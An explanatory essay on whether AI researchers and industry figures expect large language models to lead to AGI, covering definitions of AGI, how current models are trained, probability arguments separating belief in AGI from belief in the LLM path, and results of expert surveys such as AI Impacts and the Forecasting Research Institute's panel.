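# Do technologists believe that large language models will lead to AGI?

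## What is meant by AGI, by a language model and by the LLM path

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do all or nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Many people who build or study AI expect AGI to come, but opinion is more divided on whether language models will lead to it.

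Expecting AGI is common. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, found that the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, under a demanding definition. In surveys up to 2025, a minority expected AGI from scaling alone, which means improving a model with more computing power, data and parameters without otherwise changing the method. The results of 2026 have since persuaded some people who expect AGI that scaling alone will lead to it, while others think the new models still lack what earlier ones lacked.

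"Technologists" covers AI researchers, software engineers, and the staff and leaders of AI companies. These groups know different things and have different reasons to speak, so a figure for one group is poor evidence about another. Company leaders, for instance, see the next models before anyone else does, but selection and incentives also influence their forecasts (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*).

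### How developers build a current system

Pretraining comes first and is the largest stage. Developers cut an enormous body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Training pushes down a quantity known as the loss:

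loss = average of −log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of 2.08, and a model that always gives it one in two has a loss of 0.69. Scaling laws are observed regularities in how performance improves with more computing power and data, and they have held over many orders of magnitude. That is why developers kept buying more computing power. According to the estimate that Negele and colleagues use, the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

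A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers use instruction training to make it answer instead. They show the model many instructions with good responses. Then people or other models compare pairs of its answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

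Since 2024 developers have used reinforcement learning much more heavily. The model makes many attempts at a hard problem, for example in mathematics or programming, and writes out intermediate steps before each answer. A verifier then grades the attempts. It can be a program that checks whether code works or, for tasks with less clear-cut answers, another model with a marking scheme. Training strengthens the kinds of steps that led to good answers. Negele and colleagues write that the model gets better at spotting promising directions early and abandoning unproductive ones. This method gives developers a source of training signal other than human text, and they had already used most of the good text by late 2024. Users can also get better answers by paying for longer chains of steps, though the gains eventually diminish.

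Finally, developers surround the model with software that lets it search the web, run code, call other programs and keep a record of what it has done. An agent is a model that uses such software to carry out a task over many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the previous one. The network still produces one token after another, but some of those tokens are now commands that the software carries out.

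"Just an LLM" has therefore meant different things in different years. In 2020 it meant something like OpenAI's GPT-3, which handled only text, had no tools, could not properly follow instructions, and struggled to find rhymes or multiply three-digit numbers. In 2023 it meant a chatbot such as GPT-4, which had been trained to follow instructions but had not had the large-scale training on reasoning that came later. By late 2025, according to Negele and colleagues, the leading systems handled images, sound and video as well as text and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Someone who said in 2020 that language models would never reach AGI may still be right, but was talking about very different systems from those of 2025, so the claim should be reported with its date.

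At the end of 2026 the best systems do some work that used to take experts months or years. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in prerelease testing these models settled two open questions about black holes, fully designed three electronic devices that worked, and in 30 hours turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's counterpart is GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends for a user's hardest projects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that AI has also proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, found nearly a thousand security flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them, and translated a 500,000-line program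 into another programming language in under two weeks. Performance remains uneven. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the September predecessor of its current model, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

### The strict and the broad reading of the LLM path

"The LLM path" can mean reaching AGI by scaling language models alone (the strict reading) or by building systems around a language model, with further training, memory, tools and agents (the broad reading).

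The software added to a language model can greatly affect how well it performs. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments, with no instructions in words, and leaves it to work out what the goal is and how to reach it. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on it twice. The same model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which treats every company's model alike, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026). Anyone assessing what "the LLM" can do therefore has to decide which score to use.

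The two readings are sometimes hard to tell apart. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was a new method when it arrived, so by the definition above it fell outside pure scaling. It is now a standard part of training, so doing more of it looks like scaling. Two engineers could therefore agree on every fact about how Claude or GPT-6 was built and still disagree about whether scaling will be enough. The broad reading also needs a limit, because otherwise no outcome could prove it wrong. A sensible limit is that the language model must do the main cognitive work. A future machine that planned and learned by quite different means, and used a language model only to talk, would not count as a product of the LLM path. Survey questions can be looser than either reading. The 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about "current approaches", which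 respondents could take to include much besides language models.

### How high the bar for AGI stands

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, uses one of the most demanding definitions. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once machines, without human help, can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If people stayed ahead in even one trade, such as plumbing, high-level machine intelligence would not yet exist.

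Negele and colleagues define AGI much less strictly, as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Such systems need only match humans, at most of this work rather than all of it, and need not do physical work. OpenAI's definition is worded almost identically, as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it omits the word "cognitive", so it arguably covers most manual labour too.

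Definitions also differ in whom they compare AI with. Genewein and colleagues use the median human on most cognitive tasks, and judge that current models are superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses a well-educated adult. It draws on a psychological theory of cognition to divide intelligence into separate abilities, and tests AI on each; in October 2025, AI systems still lacked many of them. The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher standard, which no human meets. It requires a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Part of the gap between early and late forecasts of AGI must come from these differences in definition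 rather than from disagreement about technology.

Negele and colleagues suggest that the common milestones for AGI would plausibly arrive in this order: AI that can do AI research, then the desk-based part of all science, then all cognitive work, then physical work as well. If they are right, people who define AGI by different milestones could see the same progress and disagree for years about whether AGI had arrived.

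Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, rejects the word "general" in AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, argues that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who is good at chess for a human but weak beside a chess program that is not especially hard to write. The paper concludes that a definition of AGI based on human abilities does not describe generality, and that no system with finite resources could meet a definition that requires strong performance on everything computable. It proposes aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they cannot do.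 Such a system would be measured by how quickly it learns new skills.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk answered an earlier version of this argument in December 2025. They said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims can be true, because only Hassabis and Musk assume unlimited resources.

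The dispute over the word "general" matters less to what technologists expect than its intensity suggests. Most survey questions are about work that people do, and they would mean much the same if "general" were replaced with "as broad as a person". Goldfeder and colleagues object that a badly named goal misdirects a whole field. They may be right, but that does not make the forecasts meaningless. Their measure is more useful than this objection, because it separates doing a long list of jobs well from learning a new job quickly. A system could be far ahead on the first and behind on the second. LeCun's technical case against language models does not depend on the argument about the word.

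### Whether AGI is already here

In February 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that current language models already are AGI by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the university, they compare the models with individual people. They say AGI cannot require perfection, universal mastery or a working body, because people misremember and reason badly, nobody knows everything or masters every task, and Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on being able to move. They then rank the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation, where a March 2025 study found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next is expert work, such as olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems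 in several fields. They hold that leading models had reached both of these tiers. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans reach either.

The argument's weak point is its reliance on behaviour. The concept of intelligence was originally based on people, and a critic can say that a machine built to predict text may produce similar answers in a different way. This objection is stronger against the claim that the models have minds like ours than against the claim that they can do the work, which is what most definitions of AGI are about.

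Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates the arrival of AGI even earlier. He argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Predicting the next word takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and once a model can do it, people can ask it to do an open-ended range of things. On this view, the LLM path has already reached AGI, more or less by definition, and the remaining work is to improve it.

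The claims grew louder in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said: "For me personally, I do think we're there." The AGI Society, which publishes on AGI research, noted that neither had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Both men also have a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia supplied the more than 100,000 processors that trained it. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that the problem is wider, because many definitions of AGI come from the companies themselves and are mixed up with whatever their latest model does best. ARC Prize had warned that even a perfect score on its benchmark would not prove AGI.

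Two veterans of AGI research were unpersuaded when Musser spoke to them that month. Joscha Bach said that a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet. It would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it did only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Under most of the definitions above, doing a skilled person's work faster would count in Astra's favour, at least for the kind of work Goertzel gave it. But Bach's objection concerns how a system acquires its abilities, and Goertzel's complaint about creativity concerns whether it can originate anything. A higher score on existing tasks would not settle either question.

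## How a person can expect AGI and doubt the LLM path

To expect AGI is to expect that some method will work. To expect it from language models is to expect that one particular method will work, and will get there before any other. The second belief asks for more than the first, so it can never be the more probable of the two:

P(AGI through LLMs) = P(AGI) × P(through LLMs, given AGI)

The left-hand side is the chance that AGI arrives and that language models produce it. The last term is a conditional probability, the chance that language models produced AGI given that AGI has arrived. That term is at most 1, so the product is at most P(AGI). A person who gives AGI a 70% chance by some date can consistently give AGI through LLMs any chance from 0 to 70%.

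A yes-or-no answer doesn't separate a person's doubts about AGI from their doubts about LLMs. A person might give AGI an 80% chance before 2100, as the median expert did in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, and think LLMs are 60% likely to be the source if it comes. That implies a 48% chance that LLMs will lead to AGI before 2100. Asked whether they will, this person should answer "probably not", despite expecting AGI and thinking LLMs are its most likely source.

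Some forecasting questions cover only the case where AGI arrives. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* is a play-money betting market about the network design behind most language models. It cancels all bets if AGI has not arrived by 2049, so its price is an estimate of the chance that the first AGI will be a transformer, given that AGI arrives by then. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett's *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* had a median forecast of 95% from 267 forecasters by 2024. Deep learning includes any neural network with many layers, whatever it learns from, so the systems that LeCun wants to build instead of language models would also count. A person can therefore agree with the 95% forecast and still think the LLM path is hopeless.

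### What the human brain shows

The most general reason to expect AGI is that human brains are physical systems with general intelligence, at least by definitions that use people as the standard. The laws of physics therefore permit general intelligence, and if other materials can do what matters in a brain, engineers could in principle build a machine with the same abilities. This argument doesn't depend on language models. Hassabis makes a similar appeal to the brain in an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. His standard for AGI includes inventing something like general relativity, because a human brain has done so.

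This argument supports a high P(AGI) only over a long period. It doesn't indicate when AGI will be built, and war, cost or law could prevent anyone from building it even if it is possible. The argument also doesn't favour any method. People could tell from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but not whether a working aeroplane would flap its wings. For the same reason, a language model's differences from a brain are only weak evidence that it will not lead to AGI.

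### A worked example

Suppose a person gives the LLM path a 35% chance of producing AGI by the end of 2035 and thinks no other method can produce it by then. If the LLM path fails, this person gives other methods a 2% chance of succeeding in each year from 2036 to 2100. These figures are invented but not extreme.

The chance that all 65 years from 2036 to 2100 pass without AGI from another approach is 0.98^65, or about 0.269. For AGI not to arrive by 2100, the LLM path must also fail, and the chance of that is 0.65. Multiplying the two gives about 0.175, so the chance of AGI by 2100 is about 82.5%. LLMs account for 35 percentage points of that, or about 42%. This person is confident that AGI will arrive but thinks it will more likely come from something other than LLMs.

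The same beliefs look different at earlier dates:

| AGI by the end of | Chance of AGI | LLMs' share of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 35.0% | 100% |
| 2040 | 41.2% | 85% |
| 2050 | 52.0% | 67% |
| 2075 | 71.0% | 49% |
| 2100 | 82.5% | 42% |

The final row depends heavily on the yearly figure for other methods. Halving that figure from 2% to 1% lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 to 66% and raises the LLM share to 53%. Doubling it to 4% raises the chance of AGI to 95% and lowers the LLM share to 37%. Two people who agree completely about language models can therefore disagree about whether LLMs are the more likely source of AGI, because one of them is more hopeful about methods nobody has invented yet.

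The example also shows why news about language models can change a person's view of the LLM path but barely change their expectation of AGI. If this person raised the LLM path from 35% to 60% after seeing the results of 2026, the chance of AGI by 2100 would rise only from 82.5% to 89%, but the LLM path's share of that chance would rise from 42% to 67%. If instead 2035 ended without AGI, the chance of AGI by 2100 would fall only to 73%.

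### Why people who expect AGI soon mostly believe in LLMs

The 100% in the first row follows from the assumption that nothing else can succeed by 2035. Without that assumption, someone who rejects LLMs altogether but gives AGI even odds by the end of 2035 would need other methods to have about a 7.4% chance of succeeding in every year from 2027 on. That is nearly four times the 2% in the example, which would give only 17% over the same nine years. LLMs have a long head start, whereas somebody would still have to find the new method, show that it works and build it at full size within the decade.

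Expecting AGI while doubting the LLM path is a hard position to hold, though not a contradictory one, and LeCun has come close to it. In 2025 he said that AGI was probably "several years" away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026). By April 2026 he sounded more cautious. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports him saying that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but would not have reached it.

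A constant yearly chance is also a simplification, and there are reasons to think the true figure will fall. In a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), its host Dwarkesh Patel described the timing of AGI as "this decade or bust". He argued that limits on chips, electricity and money would prevent training compute from continuing to grow more than fourfold a year after 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers will already have made the easy discoveries. An 80,000 Hours article reaches a similar view. It suggests limits on chip-making equipment could slow the growth of training compute to about 50% a year from 2029. Its author very roughly gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to its arriving later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and adds that these numbers can move by 25 points depending on the day. Anyone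 who finds this convincing would use a yearly chance below 2% after 2035, which makes AGI less likely overall and gives LLMs a larger share of the remaining chance of AGI.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues, by contrast, that the failure of LLMs would not send the field back to the beginning. Much of the time it took to develop language models was spent building up computing power, which now exists. If someone invented a better method in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain. On this view, 2% a year might be too low.

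### Five meanings of "lead to"

People use "LLMs will lead to AGI" for at least five different claims.

The narrowest version of the LLM path is that scaling alone suffices. In a May 2025 interview, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said that human-level AI would not come from "just scaling up LLMs". Because he said "just", he could still agree with people who want to add something to LLMs.

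A looser claim is that scaling is enough when combined with further training, chiefly reinforcement learning on reasoning and long tasks. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, finds it odd to hold this view and also believe that AGI is close. Companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A system that learned as people do would pick up such skills on the job, so this effort would be wasted if one were nearly here. His argument is strongest against people who expect a human-like learner very soon, and weaker against those who think a long enough list of trained skills would itself meet the definition of AGI.

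Others mean only that a language model will be one component of AGI. This matches the broad reading only if that component does the main cognitive work. Manifold's market *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* stood at 74% in June 2025, but its traders could not agree on what counted as an LLM reaching AGI. One compared the language model to a car's engine, which is essential but is not the car. Another asked how to count an agent with hand-coded memory that uses a language model to plan. The rules also made "yes" an easier answer, since they required only that a suitable LLM could exist and run on all the world's computers, not that anyone would build it.

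A fourth possibility is that LLMs do the research that finds their successor. A commenter who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, argued for this under Patel's June 2025 post. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as readily as a person does. The commenter gave even odds by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then speed up the search for better algorithms. In that case, LLMs would lead to AGI even if the AGI itself contained no language model. This also offers an answer to Patel's puzzle about reinforcement learning, because the trained skills would be worth having if one of them was AI research.

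Finally, the LLM boom might speed up or delay AGI through its effects on money, people and openness, whatever the models can do.

Each of the first three claims implies the next. If scaling alone is enough, then scaling plus training is enough, and in either case a language model is at least a component. A consistent person must therefore consider each claim at least as probable as the one before it. The other two claims are about causes rather than design, and do not fit into that order.

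Consider an imaginary engineer who thinks that no amount of training will make a language model learn on the job. She expects a new kind of learning system that uses a language model as its store of knowledge, and she expects AI programmers to do much of the work of finding it. Supposing that AGI arrives, her estimates might be these:

| What "lead to" means | Her estimate, given AGI | Her answer |
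|---|---|---|
| Scaling alone suffices | 10% | No |
| Scaling plus further training suffices | 35% | No |
| An LLM is at least a component | 80% | Yes |
| LLMs do the research that finds the successor | 55% | Yes |
| The LLM boom brings AGI closer | 70% | Yes |

Her views are the same throughout the table. One survey could count her as a sceptic and another as a believer, and both would have recorded her answer correctly.

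Something like this happened to Hassabis in January 2026. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) grouped him with LeCun as an expert who held that LLMs are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis had said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, and named learning from a few examples, continual learning, long-term memory and better planning as gaps. But he told Kantrowitz at Davos that he was sure large foundation models (broadly trained models, including systems that handle images and video as well as text) would be a key component of AGI, and that he disagreed with LeCun that they were a dead end. He considered it an open question whether they would be "a key component or the only component", and leaned towards the former. He probably belongs with the imaginary engineer, at least on the first three rows.

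Better questions are easy to write. Manifold's *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* lets people choose among "transformers scale the best", "transformers are still key" with other breakthroughs added, another kind of large foundation model, and a new paradigm. Only nine people had traded on it, so its prices are weak evidence, but Hassabis and LeCun would have fallen under different options.

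### Has the LLM boom delayed AGI?

The best-known claim that the focus on LLMs has delayed AGI comes from François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmark. In June 2024, when he was at Google, he told Patel in *Francois Chollet* that OpenAI had delayed AGI by several years, "probably like 5-10". He said OpenAI's example had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and excitement about LLMs had drawn money and people away from other approaches. He called LLMs "an off-ramp on the path to AGI". By his account, perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

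Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted the remark in October 2026, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but it dates from before the first reasoning models, so it is not a judgment of GPT-6.

Parts of the claim are plausible. Mike Knoop, who funded the ARC prize with Chollet, pointed out in the same interview that open publication had led to the transformer, and so to language models. According to Kahn, LeCun complained at Davos that everyone in Silicon Valley was "digging the same trench". Even Astral Codex Ten, which is far more optimistic about scaling, accepts that the leading companies will not risk a new paradigm while scaling language models still yields gains.

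The figure of five to ten years is much weaker. Chollet did not derive it, and it compares real history with one nobody can observe, in which ChatGPT never took off. The boom has also paid for chips and data centres that a successor to LLMs could use. Some of the money now goes to rival approaches. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to build world models, and Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes other researchers making similar bets. Most importantly, the claim depends on LLMs not leading to AGI. If they do, concentrating effort on them will have brought AGI forward.

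Even if Chollet is right about the delay, it matters less over a longer horizon. In the worked example, suppose the boom holds back other methods by ten years, so that their 2% a year starts in 2046 instead of 2036. The chance of AGI by 2050 then drops from 52% to 41%, but the chance by 2100 drops only from 82.5% to 79%. Someone could therefore fully accept Chollet's claim and remain nearly as confident of AGI this century.

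### The four combinations of belief

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects AGI and thinks that the current kind of model will get there. At Davos in January 2026, according to Kahn, he said that AI models would do the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said a year earlier that his company knew how to build AGI. Neither man claimed that scaling alone would be enough, and both companies rely heavily on further training. They also sell these models, so the two men's statements are better evidence that people hold this combination of beliefs than that the beliefs are right.

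LeCun is the clearest example of someone who expects human-level AI and rejects the LLM path. He said at Brown that the industry's expectation of reaching human-level intelligence with LLMs was "complete BS", and at Davos he ruled out reaching it by training LLMs at all, a stronger claim than he made in May 2025. He still agreed that LLMs are useful and that there is a market for them in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, an interview by an investor in his company. He now has his own money and reputation invested in an alternative to LLMs, as Amodei has in LLMs.

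A person can doubt that AGI will arrive and still think that, if it does, LLMs will probably be the source. They might give AGI a 10% chance this century and LLMs a 90% chance of being the source if it comes, which makes the chance of both 9%. They cannot consistently think that AGI is unlikely but that AGI through LLMs is likely, because P(AGI through LLMs) cannot exceed P(AGI). A related and more common position is to doubt that AGI is a useful concept while taking language models very seriously. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects, so a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. They compare AI to electricity and, as the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes them, do not mean by this to "understate its impact". Their answer to a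 survey question about whether LLMs will lead to AGI would therefore reveal little about their views.

A person can also consistently doubt both AGI and the LLM path. They might think that brains do something no computer can copy, or that governments will stop the work before it succeeds. More often, people doubt that AGI will arrive by a particular date. In June 2025 Patel thought AI probably wouldn't learn on the job like a person before 2032, and that December he described himself as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term". He doubted that AGI would arrive by 2028, through LLMs or otherwise, but expected it with some confidence within a few decades.

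## What surveys say about whether and when AGI will come

Most surveys about AGI ask only whether it will come, or by what year, and not which method would produce it. In the largest, a team at University College London surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The 4,260 people in the sample had all posted AI papers online since 2020, and 77% worked in universities or research organisations.

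The team gave no definition of AGI and no date, which makes the 51% hard to interpret. Someone who gives AGI a 90% chance could reasonably deny that it is inevitable, while someone who expects it in three hundred years could agree that it is. Among those who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% named hype as their biggest worry about AI, compared with 2% of those who did. Some of the people who disagreed may have been objecting to the hype around AGI rather than estimating its chances.

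The team invited 99,516 researchers and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. It analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, uses the 4% figure when she compares this survey with the ones she leads at AI Impacts. Her 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%.

### Dates from the AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023 AI Impacts sent a survey to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. It paid participants, and 2,778 people responded. They answered about a year before developers began training language models heavily on reasoning, so their forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

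*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that the 1,714 researchers who answered the question gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. This is the demanding standard described earlier, which includes physical work. The researchers were not asked whether companies would adopt it by then.

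Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The others received three time spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability of the milestone within each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve of probability over time to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047, but individual curves differ widely.

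AI Impacts put a very similar question to 774 people about occupations instead of tasks. It asked when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. These answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. The same gap appeared in both earlier surveys:

| Survey year | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation |
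|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

### Why the gap between tasks and occupations matters

An occupation consists largely of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. The occupation date should therefore be about the same as the task date, or earlier, but it was 69 years later. AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so differences between the groups who answered are unlikely to explain the gap.

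Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before giving a date for all occupations, people also had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a particular difficult job probably brings to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not.

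Another explanation is that a job is more than the sum of its tasks, but the wording of the two questions excludes most of the reasons this might be so. In real jobs, customers may want to deal with a person, or the law may require one. Both questions asked respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, and to consider whether automation was feasible rather than whether it would be adopted.

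The gap looks smaller in probability than in years. A straight line between the two published points for occupations gives about a 15% chance by 2047, when the task answers reach 50%. That 35-point difference is still large, but it seems less absurd than 69 years. When people think an event has only a small chance of happening in any given year, a modest change in that chance moves the 50% date by decades. The answers roughly fit a constant yearly chance of 2.8% for tasks and 0.7% for occupations.

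The form of the answer also affected the date. People who gave years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. A headline date such as 2047 could therefore easily have been a decade earlier or later if AI Impacts had used only one form.

Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept its wording almost the same. Both dates moved much closer between 2022 and 2023, and both shifts were statistically significant. Even the 34-year answer in 2023 was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022. But for 32 specific tasks included in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved only one year closer on average, while the date for all tasks together moved thirteen years closer. The launch of ChatGPT may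 have changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than it changed their view of any particular skill.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. Grace wrote in an October 2025 post on the AI Impacts blog that the results were "coming soon", but the blog has no later posts and lists no results from that round. The newest published forecasts in the series are therefore more than three years old.

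### The 2026 expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, is much more recent. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency.

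The eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and used the institute's demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms strong professionals in every desk-based occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance, and the group's median year, on the same assumption, was 2047.

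It would be easy to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but the date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying by 0.8 puts it back:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The last column is approximate because it combines medians from two separate questions. It suggests that the overall chance given by the experts reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

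That is about ten years later than the AI Impacts survey's 2047, even though LEAP asked after two and a half more years of fast progress and left out physical work. The later date doesn't necessarily mean that experts became more pessimistic, because LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI, and its definition requires a product that people can buy, whereas AI Impacts asked only what would be feasible. The institute also isn't entirely consistent about its definition. A footnote to its summary describes AGI as a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, rather than one that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation.

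### Forecasting what other people will think

LEAP asks for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panelists will agree that AGI exists, and for the year in which that will happen. A panel vote gives a clear way to decide whether a forecast came true, but it means that people are forecasting when the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it first exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035 but expects colleagues to dispute it until 2045 should answer 2045. Such a delay is plausible, since people were already arguing in September 2026 about whether AGI had arrived.

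An earlier LEAP question of this kind led to a reporting error. In its first wave, in 2025, the panel read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and predicted what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at that time. The average expert expected 23% to choose rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

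Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If a pollster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 80% or more. A panelist could be sure that progress would be slow, expect 23% of colleagues to see it as rapid, and answer 23%. One of the LEAP report's co-authors at first defended the wording, arguing that the judgment of a crowd can be used as a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had changed the report and the announcement, which now say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

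Bouchard was right about this, but the 2026 AGI result does not have the same error. That question asked for the probability of a majority, so the 80% is a probability. However, it is the probability that panelists will agree about AGI, which could differ from the probability of AGI itself if their standards rise or fall over the years.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was too ambitious, since it included AI that could do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard called it "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". The co-author replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. When readers interpret a description so differently, the same answer can reflect very different expectations.

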